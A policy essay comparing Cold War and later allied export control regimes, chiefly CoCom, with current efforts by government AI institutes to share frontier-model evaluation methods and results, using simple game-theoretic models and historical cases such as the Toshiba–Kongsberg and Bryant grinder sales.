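# Allied Export Controls and Their Lessons for Sharing Frontier AI Evaluations

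## Export control regimes and frontier AI evaluations

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 1949, the United States and its allies have coordinated their controls in peacetime through standing arrangements called regimes. The first, CoCom, restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and China until 1994. The four regimes that followed it still operate.

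Since 2023, several governments that take part in allied export controls have set up public institutes to test the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models, for abilities that could cause severe harm. These governments disagree about who may see the results, who may test a new model first and, since 2026, who outside the United States may use the strongest American models. Export control officials argued over similar questions for decades and left an unusually long record.

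### Licences, lists and dual-use goods

A computer-controlled milling machine cuts metal into complicated shapes by moving a spinning tool along a programmed path. The same machine can make propellers for freighters or propellers so quiet that submarines become hard to track. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found these quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Lind and Mastanduno recount in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that US investigators then learned that the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, in breach of CoCom's rules.

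The machine is a dual-use item because it has both civilian and military uses. According to Casey's (2023) briefing for the US Congress, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, American law also applies the term to civilian goods with terrorist or law-enforcement applications. Dual-use items cause most of the difficulty in export control. Hardly anyone in CoCom argued for selling tanks to Moscow, but a ban on machine tools cost manufacturers legitimate sales.

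A control list sets out the items that a manufacturer needs a licence to export. Its entries define items by technical parameters, which for a milling machine might be the number of axes along which it can move at once and how accurately it positions the tool. The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A firm whose product falls within an entry applies to its own government for a licence, and officials consider the product, the buyer and the intended use before deciding. Lists have gaps, so members of the missile regime and of its nuclear counterpart also operate "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for a weapons programme.

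Casey gives three reasons why the United States has controlled exports: to keep goods from certain foreign buyers, to stop certain sellers from supplying them, and to signal disapproval of something a foreign government has done. The first is the most common and most needs allies' cooperation. If a Soviet factory could buy an equivalent machine in another country, an American firm that was barred from selling to it would lose a sale, and little else would change.

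### Five regimes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) formed in November 1949 and began work in January 1950 with seven members. It never had a treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that anyone had ever written the founding agreement down. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and CoCom had no power to enforce them. This informality suited governments that wanted to play down their part in a trade embargo. Australia joined in 1989, bringing CoCom to 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994.

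Three narrower regimes were created while CoCom still existed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could turn technology bought for peaceful purposes into an explosive device. Australia convened the Australia Group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and the G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime two years later. The Wassenaar Arrangement then took over CoCom's broad field of conventional arms and dual-use goods.

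| Regime | Founded | Members | Subject | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 (ended 1994) | 17 by 1989 | Arms, nuclear items and dual-use goods bound for the Soviet bloc and China | Unanimity |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Nuclear material and equipment; dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear weapons programme | Consensus |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | Consensus |
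| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | Missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, with their parts and technology | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Consensus |

None of the five rests on a treaty. The Australia Group states that its participants take on no legally binding obligations, and the other surviving regimes describe themselves similarly. Legal force comes from national law, or in Europe from EU law. In September 2026, for instance, the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's dual-use list. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the update brought the list into line with decisions that three of the regimes had taken the year before. An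 exporter in Germany or Spain who ignores the new entries breaks EU law.

The table makes the regimes look more alike than they are. CoCom targeted the Communist bloc, kept its proceedings secret and admitted only aligned states. The later regimes are not aimed at any named country and are open in principle to almost any country the existing members will accept. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and to the nuclear and missile regimes, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

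The two regimes also differ greatly in what members decide together. In CoCom, a government that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the other members' permission for that sale, called an exception. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision to allow or refuse a sale is the "sole responsibility" of each state. Members decide by consensus what goes on the control list, but none can veto another's exports. A "CoCom for AI" would therefore require governments to give up far more control than a "Wassenaar for AI".

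### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. If the concern is cyberattack, the testers first specify who might misuse the model, against what target, and which part of the attack they could not manage alone. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, calls this step threat modelling and counts it as part of good scientific practice. Because "good at hacking" is too vague to test, the testers need a specific capability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a web server without human help.

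Next the testers build tasks that stand in for the harm. For cyberattacks, they can give the model a sealed-off copy of a computer network and record how far it gets. Biology is harder because a realistic test could end with a working pathogen. Testers instead use questions about laboratory problems, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a safe but similar task with and without the model's help.

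The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Testers therefore vary the instructions, add tools and allow more attempts. Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. For this reason, developers frequently give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards agency.

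Two inspectors who measure a machine tool's accuracy with the same gauge should get the same figure, whereas an AI model's score depends partly on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability being tested. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the testers did not find it with the time and tools they had.

The testers or the developer then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or restrictions are meant to apply. Many developers publish thresholds in their safety policies. These thresholds usually describe real-world effects, such as giving a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, while the tests produce scores on tasks. Somebody has to judge whether the scores show that the model could have that effect, and competent people can disagree even when they accept all the scores.

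The last step is to decide on safeguards. A developer might release the model to everyone, add filters that block dangerous requests, admit only vetted users, or hold the model back. A deployment restriction is any limit on whether a model is released, to whom, or with which protections. The developer usually makes this choice, and a government institute that ran some of the tests can only advise.

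### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models before release and have the fullest access to them. The two best-known government testers are British and American. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and works mostly by voluntary agreement with developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

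The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, also relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That autumn its name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the US Department of Commerce, the name changed because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

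NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks among CAISI's tasks, along with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. An ally that receives a test result from CAISI is therefore dealing with a body that also has a commercial mandate.

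The European Union's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. The remaining evaluators are independent organizations, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR, that generally depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

The public institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that it took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. Of its ten members, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to CoCom in its last years. The other four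 are the European Union, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The Network does not include China, which belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or Russia, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Methods, results and restrictions

People who discuss "cooperation on AI testing" often conflate three activities: sharing test methods, sharing test results and agreeing to restrict a model. A government can do any one of them without the others.

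The Network has gone furthest in sharing methods, which means telling others how to run a test. It completed its first guidance document in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing benchmarks, elicitation and keeping comparable records. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* notes that the guidance leaves out uplift studies, red-team testing (in which people attack a system to find its weak points) and tests of models that act as agents. It also leaves out how to interpret results. These omissions cover much of what a government would need to call a model dangerous. Even methods are not always safe to publish, and Canada's institute has argued for openness in general while holding back sensitive material such as test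 questions on chemical weapons or techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

Sharing results means telling others what a particular model can do. Some results are public. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reported that two leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a finding that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of system is a trade secret and a warning, and possibly a guide for attackers. The Network's founding mission statement refers to sharing the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to decide what is appropriate. An institute also needs access to a model before it has any results to share. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,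 2026) reported that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

The nearest equivalent to what CoCom did would be an agreement among several governments to limit a model's release or use, which the Network does not attempt. When the Network was founded, its members chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of more countries. Two members could get the same score from the same test on the same model and still respond in opposite ways without breaking any promise to each other.

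Members of export control regimes agree on technical definitions, tell one another about sales they have refused, and require licences for the same items. But CoCom's members worked out their definitions because they had already decided to withhold something. The AI institutes have started with definitions and have no settled view on whether any joint restriction should follow. What does the export control regimes' record suggest about how far the AI institutes and their governments can cooperate, and about what is likely to stop them?

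## Withholding goods and sharing findings as cooperation problems

Lessons from CoCom apply to the AI institutes' testing only if three premises are true. The first is that allied governments could not have controlled exports without one another's help. The second is that governments cooperating on AI evaluations have similar reasons to cooperate and to cheat. The third is that the conditions that held the export control coalitions together also exist for AI.

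### Did export controls need several suppliers?

Lind and Mastanduno think effective controls nearly always need coordination among suppliers. When the United States controlled more goods than its allies did, the Soviet military went on acquiring advanced technology and American firms lost business to European and Japanese competitors. The United States also made side deals with suppliers outside CoCom, first with neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland and later, as more countries learned to make the listed goods, with Austria, Finland and South Korea. The underlying problem is that a buyer can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the controls, which export officials call foreign availability.

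Research on economic sanctions seems to suggest the opposite. Drezner (2000) reported that no statistical test had found a significant positive link between international cooperation and successful sanctions, and that in at least four studies the successful cases had the least cooperation. But those studies concern economic coercion, in which one government tries to make another change its policy. One important trading partner may be able to do that alone. Keeping a machine out of a factory is a narrower aim, and one willing seller can defeat it. These results are a good reason not to assume that a bigger coalition is always stronger, but they do little to weaken the premise about suppliers.

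### Two games about selling

Whether allies can jointly withhold goods depends on how the harm from their sales adds up. In an example with invented numbers, three allied states each have a firm that could sell a machine tool to a rival, and each sale earns the seller 4.

In one version, the rival needs only a single machine, because its engineers will copy it. The first sale lowers every member's payoff by 5, and later sales do no further harm. If the other two states hold back, a state that sells gains 4 but loses 5, ending at −1, so it does better to hold back and stay at 0. If another state has already sold, holding back leaves a state at −5 and selling leaves it at −1, so it does better to sell. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each state wants to do whatever the others do.

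Holding back takes considerable trust. A state that sells gets −1 whatever the others do, while a state that holds back gets −5 if any other state sells. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the chance that another state sells is below one in five. With two partners who decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back. In a coalition of 17, the size of CoCom at the end, each of the 16 partners would have to be nearly 99 per cent likely to do so.

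In the other version, each sale makes every member lose 3, perhaps because each machine equips another shipyard. A state that sells gains 4 and loses 3 from its own sale, so it comes out 1 ahead whatever the others do. All three therefore sell, and each gains 4 and loses 9, ending at −5 when all could have stayed at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain of its partners' restraint still gains by selling.

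| One state's result | Neither partner sells | One partner sells | Both partners sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game: hold back | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Assurance game: sell | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: sell | +1 | −2 | −5 |

The two games call for different remedies. In the assurance game, states mainly need good evidence that the others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this case for AI, arguing that if governments could check one another's precautions, they would worry less that a rival might exploit their caution by cutting corners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state also needs to expect a penalty for defection, which means breaking the coalition's agreement. The penalty need not be large. If the partners would notice a sale and respond by selling freely for one round, the seller would gain 1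 now and lose 5 later. But an unnoticed sale brings no penalty, and the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales went unnoticed for years.

Outside suppliers also matter more in the assurance game, because one sale by a non-member removes every member's reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each sale that the members forgo still spares each of them a loss of 3, even after a non-member sells.

Scholars disagree about which game CoCom's members were playing. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, found three answers in the literature. Some scholars treated CoCom as a collaboration problem, like the prisoner's dilemma, in which members need monitoring and penalties. Others saw a coordination problem, in which states must agree on one policy but then have no reason to abandon it. Lisa Martin described a "suasion" game, in which a dominant state would restrict its own exports anyway and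 must press or pay the others to join. Mastanduno's history of CoCom does not fit the suasion model well, since he thought American threats to cut off aid were never credible and that the Korean War did more to persuade the allies.

How states classify a cooperation problem affects what sort of institution they think they need. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateralism, in which states cooperate under rules that apply to all of them alike, can solve coordination problems efficiently but does not suit collaboration problems. Lipson saw members of the Wassenaar Arrangement disagreeing about which kind of problem they faced. The Americans wanted monitoring and enforcement because they expected cheating, while the Europeans thought the main trouble was that national policies did not match, and that penalties would make things worse.

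### A game about testing

Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation costs 6 and its result is worth 4 to each of the three states. No state will run it alone, because it would lose 2. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 2.

A state that could get the result without contributing would do even better, with a payoff of 4. But the partners can withhold the result from a state that has not contributed, so it must choose between contributing for a payoff of 2 and getting nothing. In CoCom, by contrast, a government that let its firms sell to Moscow still benefited from its allies' restraint, and they could not withdraw that benefit from it alone. In this respect, it should be easier to get governments to share findings than to withhold goods.

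Suppose the model belongs to a firm in one of the three states, and a leaked result would expose that firm's secrets or show attackers what to try. That firm's state would bear all the damage. Sharing left it 2 better off before counting leaks, so it stops benefiting once the probability of a leak times the damage it would do reaches 2. If a leak would do 20 worth of damage, the state should pull out when the overall chance of one reaches 10 per cent, or roughly 5 per cent for each partner.

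Its partners would still want the result at that point. The three states together gain 6 from the test before any leak, so sharing benefits the group until the expected leak cost reaches 6. Between that point and 6, the partners can keep the owner sharing by paying more of the bill. At an expected leak cost of 3, splitting the bill equally leaves the owner with a net loss of 1. If the partners pay the whole bill, at 3 each, all three states have a net gain of 1.

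Once the owner has run the test and paid for it, it gains nothing more by sending the result abroad, so even a small risk of a leak is a reason not to. Partners who want results therefore have to agree on terms before the test or offer something in return every time.

These games fit different parts of the AI institutes' work. Sharing test methods is close to a coordination problem, because leaks usually do little harm and everybody gains from comparable tests. The Network's progress there is what we would expect from Martin's argument. Sharing results is the testing game, in which a leak mainly harms the country that hosts the developer. Only an agreement to restrict models would put governments in the position of CoCom's members, with each tempted to let its own firms sell. The premise about similar incentives is therefore sound for joint restrictions but mostly wrong for shared findings.

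### CoCom's favourable conditions

*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of American export controls, says that the effectiveness of multilateral controls depends on a regime's membership, its goals and targets, and its mechanisms. Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom was unusually lucky in all of these, yet its members still quarreled constantly. They compare it with the current American effort to keep advanced chip technology from China and find only one condition as good now as it was then: the United States and its close partners still make most of the technology in question.

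The other three comparisons favour CoCom. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba repeatedly reminded them of the threat. Today the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, and South Korea worries about provoking it. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of the CoCom countries' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also met regularly, and its decisions bound all members at the same time. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have used the time between countries' announcements to stockpile equipment.

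Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise against a new CoCom, which would force governments to choose sides. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) had argued for one three years earlier, because they thought the joint response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given a core group of "techno-democracies" their first opportunity since the Cold War to create it. That response showed that allies can still act together quickly against a country most of them already regard as a threat. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same over China, and weaker still for AI, where no single country is the problem.

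Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, found that cooperation within CoCom grew as the Soviet threat faded. Cooperation should have declined if a shared threat held CoCom together. They divided cooperative behaviour into six categories and compared CoCom's record in 1985–89 and 1990–94. Cooperation grew in most categories during the last years of the Cold War and in all six after 1989. They thought the best explanation was that members had come to see themselves as a community of liberal states.

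The increase in the earlier period is easy to believe. According to the National Academies, after a high-level meeting in 1985 CoCom's members moved to continuous review of the control lists, tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, admitted Spain, appointed advisers with military expertise and began courting non-members. The later increase is more surprising. It is also harder to interpret, because the Soviet Union still existed for the first two of those five years, and cooperation may have become easier as members disagreed over fewer sales they badly wanted to make. In November 1993 the members agreed to shut CoCom down, even though their cooperation had been increasing. Lipson attributes that decision to commercial competition, resentment of American dominance and a fear that the controls were holding back market reform in the former communist countries.

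Cupitt and Grillot's result rules out the simplest version of the threat argument, in which cooperation stops when the enemy goes away. Habits, staff and a sense of common identity can keep a coalition together for some years. That is mildly encouraging for the AI institutes, most of which belong to liberal democracies. But CoCom's members had four decades of facing a shared enemy to form those habits, while the Network dates from 2024.

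### Five differences, and how much they matter

Critics of the analogy can point to at least five differences. Some weaken the analogy less than they appear to, and one or two favour the AI institutes.

CoCom's members agreed on an adversary before they argued about particular goods. Governments that test AI models worry variously about terrorists, criminals, rival states and accidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found the same complaint in work that compares AI with nuclear weapons: nothing has yet given governments a common view of AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. But later export control regimes have managed without a named enemy. Lipson traces the will to replace CoCom partly to alarm at how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced by 1991. Without a named enemy, though, the new arrangement was looser. Talks stalled for months over Russian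 arms sales to Iran, because Washington was ready to go ahead without Russia and the Europeans were not. The lack of an adversary matters less for sharing findings, because a government that learns a model can break into hospital networks will want to protect its hospitals, whoever the attacker might be.

The concentration of frontier developers in one country is a more serious problem. Several CoCom members made advanced machine tools or electronics, so each of them could wreck the embargo and each had something to contribute. Chip controls still work this way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that they rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But the strongest AI models come from American companies, so the US government can restrict them without other countries' agreement, and its allies have few test results of comparable value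 to exchange. The games above assume three equal states, so they represent this situation poorly.

This imbalance may shrink. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That lead gives Washington a reason to act alone. But by that estimate, an American restriction on a given level of ability would keep it scarce for well under a year unless other suppliers joined in, and the closest one, China, is not an ally.

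Private firms hold most of the evidence about what frontier models can do. Exporters in CoCom's day also knew more than officials, but they told the government in their licence applications what they wanted to sell and to whom. Under voluntary agreements, a developer can decline to give British or American testers a model, or give them access on condition that they keep the results to themselves. This is an obstacle to sharing, though legislatures could remove much of it by requiring disclosure.

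Software is also easy to copy. A Soviet shipyard needed more milling machines to make more propellers, but somebody who obtains a model's trained parameters can run as many copies as their computers allow and pass the file on. The first release does nearly all the damage, so an agreement to keep a dangerous model's parameters secret looks less like the prisoner's dilemma and more like the assurance game. A state that trusts its partners has no wish to cheat, but a single careless member or outside developer can make everyone else's restraint pointless. Copying matters less while a developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can cut off a customer at any time, which no machine-tool maker could do after delivery.

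The last difference is that an AI model can cause harm in the country that built it and in every allied country that uses it. CoCom existed to keep members' products from rival countries, and Japan did not consider its own milling machines a threat to itself. Allies are customers as well as partners, so they have a stronger claim to AI test results than CoCom's members had to one another's industrial secrets. But the host government also wants to protect its exporter, which could lose sales if a result is worrying. Safety regulation of aircraft or nuclear power may be a closer precedent for this part of the problem. Hatz found that researchers who use such precedents for domestic AI regulation are fairly optimistic about them.

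### What earlier comparisons found

Most researchers who compare AI with past security agreements have studied cases other than export controls. Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history, some of which also draw on fields such as aviation and biotechnology. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, and most of these also stress how badly it would fit. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they would struggle to keep track of software that private companies revise every few months. Hatz replies that even an analogy that supplies no template can give people useful concepts, show them what failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. One useful failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. According to one study in the review, the Soviet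 Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

That is a fair defence, but it sets a much lower standard, because an analogy that supplies concepts and warnings need not predict anything. Hatz also reports that the reviewed researchers have doubts of their own, because nuclear weapons are a single case and nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different policy.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements: the IAEA, the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement. It concludes that verification is essential, that agreements have to balance openness against secrecy and adapt as technology changes, and that sharing benefits helps attract members. The main evidence that verification is essential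 comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

Their other cases complicate the lesson. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Syria used chemical weapons despite the inspectors. Russia stopped New START inspections in 2022, yet both sides said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits. Inspection powers probably help, but the five arrangements differ in almost every other respect, so comparing them cannot show how much.

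Researchers are also biased in which precedents they choose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes its strongest models from the nuclear and chemical treaties, which are binding and have inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) starts from the similarities between nuclear material and advanced chips, which are both countable and come from a few producers, and endorses no single model. Both papers focus mainly on checking what states do with physical things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists CoCom and its successors as analogues, but in a footnote.

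Treaties between rivals are natural precedents for getting the United States and China to limit AI together. They are less help with the current disputes among allies, who have no treaty or inspectors and disagree about who should see test results. CoCom's members also argued for 44 years without a treaty or inspectors, but Wasil and colleagues left CoCom out.

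## How allies agreed on control lists

CoCom's members spent most of their time arguing about what belonged on three lists. The munitions list covered military items, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissile material. The industrial list covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members embargoed some industrial items, allowed the sale of others up to a fixed quantity, and allowed the sale of a third group if the exporting country reported each sale and monitored how the buyer used the goods.

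### From a proposal to a national licence

Members reviewed the lists every three or four years. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes the procedure for the 1979 review. A government that wanted to add, delete or amend an entry had to submit its proposal at least four months before the review began. Other members could reply with counterproposals, but only on items already proposed for change, so unchallenged entries usually stayed the same.

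The review had two rounds. In the first, delegates in Paris drafted the changes they could all accept. In the second, they could reopen an item if two countries wanted to revise it. If every member accepted the result, the new list took effect 60 days later.

Much of the technical argument took place earlier, in the members' capitals. In Washington, specialists from several agencies examined each item. They asked which countries could make it, what civilians and armed forces used it for, whether it had substitutes, and whether engineers could copy it by taking one apart. Industry committees advised them. These groups tended to disperse between reviews, so the United States was sometimes late in forming a position. In most other member countries the defence ministry had little say, according to *Elements of a New Response*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1991 study.

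CoCom's list was secret, but each government wrote the agreed entries into its own export regulations, and several published them. Anyone could work out most of CoCom's list by taking the published American list and removing the items marked as controlled only by the United States.

### A number for computers

*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) dates CoCom's first controls on computers to 1958. Ten years later the American delegation argued that members should sell China none of the models CoCom controlled, because computers could help it build more efficient nuclear warheads and more accurate missiles. The British delegation wanted to relax the controls on computers that were not intended for weapons or space exploration, since governments also needed them for censuses and geological surveys. Computers could serve all these purposes, so a ban would also stop sales to census offices, while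 the British proposal depended on buyers' intentions, which customs officers cannot see.

Officials used a computer's power as a proxy for its purpose, rating each machine by its processing data rate, or how many bits it could handle per second. In March 1974, the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* raised the limit for a simplified American licensing procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials would review faster machines case by case and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The memorandum also ordered work on an American position for CoCom's next review of computers.

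In 1984 CoCom's members set their ceiling for computer ratings at 48 million, 50% higher than before, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Selling a computer rated at or above that level required the consent of all 15 members, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. A computer rated between 28 and 48 million went through a 30-day review, in which American officials expected members to lean towards approval if the buyer seemed suitable. Exporters could find the rating from the machine's specifications, and officials could compare it with the threshold without knowing anything about missiles.

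This approach failed when the danger lay in a feature that nobody had thought to measure. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes an example. In 1970 an American firm applied to sell the Soviet Union five systems for analysing seismic data, which oil companies use to find likely reservoirs. Reviewers compared the equipment's speed and capacity with the control thresholds and found it mostly well within them. They overlooked its array processors, which could also help a navy hunt submarines, a use widely reported since 1968. The United States did not add array processors to its control list until eight years after that first sale.

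### What unanimity did

Every change to the lists needed the consent of all members. Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, points out that this applied to removing items as well as adding them. Any one government could therefore block a new item or keep an old one on the list. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan asked for large cuts for years, and the United States largely resisted them until 1990.

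A government that failed to get an item removed from the list could still enforce the control half-heartedly, which Lewis considers the main problem with the procedure. A Soviet buyer could then look for a supplier in the country with the weakest enforcement. Disputed items were therefore often controlled only about as strictly as the least willing member wanted, regardless of the official list.

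The veto also gave members a stake in the result. *Elements of a New Response* attributes CoCom's ability to work without a treaty to consensus and its narrow purpose. Japan copied the embargo list into its own licensing rules, and the list gave it a convenient excuse if China pressed it to sell ships or machinery with military uses. In interviews for *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, West German and French officials called CoCom useful, though they complained about how the Americans behaved in it. Their sense of ownership had limits, though. Some French officials dismissed CoCom as a relic of the Cold War, and its headquarters stood in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. French officials also suspected that members sometimes blocked a rival's sale until their own firms could make the same product.

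Governments could get around a veto. A government that thought a sale important enough could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead after the others had refused. A State Department official counted only about 12 such exceptions in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case out of CoCom and negotiated directly with other leaders, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

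### Permission for a single sale

A firm that wanted an exception for an embargoed item applied through its own government to the other members, whose delegates met weekly in Paris to consider such cases. Approval had to be unanimous, and the delegates had 18 days to decide. If they could not, the case was automatically postponed for two weeks, after which the requesting government could grant extensions a week at a time.

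The United States missed these deadlines most often. In Washington, each request went to officials from five departments, with the CIA advising. If the officials disagreed, it went to more senior committees. Auditors who examined 76 requests from 1977 found that some American officials involved did not know the deadlines existed.

Exceptions grew quickly during détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s. The value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. By the mid-1970s, governments were submitting more than a thousand requests a year.

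| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 (41%) | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 (44%) | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 (43%) | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 (39%) | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

The United States had a reputation as CoCom's strictest member, yet it asked for more exceptions than any other. In 1977 it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom rejected, and none of the 31 requests was American. Europeans called this hypocrisy, though much of the pattern was due to computers, which made up well over half of the exceptions approved that year and for which American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers.

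CoCom approved almost all requests by number, but a much smaller share by value. In 1976 members approved 84 per cent of requests but only $162 million of the $446 million in proposed sales. Governments withdrew requests worth another $187 million, nearly all of them from outside the United States. Some of those sales may have fallen through for commercial reasons, but a withdrawal could also conceal a veto.

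The United States asked to sell a laser with welding equipment to a Soviet car factory, but withdrew the request in 1978. According to GAO, another member had objected because the United States had recently blocked that member's request to sell the same type of equipment to the same factory. American officials later licensed lasers without the welding equipment, even though the factory could buy welding accessories without a licence.

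Officials could also approve a sale subject to conditions on how the buyer used the goods. When an American firm wanted to supply a large computer system to the Soviet Kama River truck plant in 1975, a task force proposed ten safeguards against military use. The firm refused to let its employees report on how the plant used the computer, because the Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. Officials settled for monthly reports from the plant's own representative, countersigned by the firm. The Commerce Department had lost the final licence, so GAO could not confirm that it included all the safeguards.

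Members also used exceptions to gain access to markets. Gong argues that by the late 1960s governments were competing for Chinese customers while helping one another get sales approved. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, describe a "no exceptions" policy adopted after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Under this policy, members agreed not to request exceptions for Soviet buyers while the occupation continued.

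### The Bryant grinders

In 1972 the United States licensed an American firm to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which have both military and civilian uses. It was one of the most criticized sales of the détente years. GAO does not name the firm, but the date and product match the sale by the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company. The United States had recently tried and failed to bring such equipment under CoCom's controls, so the sale needed only an American licence and did not go through the exceptions procedure.

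The US government had revoked similar licences in 1961. Four months before the government approved the 1972 sale, an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusal, despite evidence that foreign manufacturers sold comparable machines. Its advice reached the White House shortly before President Nixon visited Moscow, and officials reopened the case after he returned.

The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer, where he saw American and Swiss grinders running side by side and concluded that they were comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without considering whether Switzerland might agree to withhold its own machines, and the sale went ahead. Nixon's stated policy had been to disregard the availability of foreign equivalents when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

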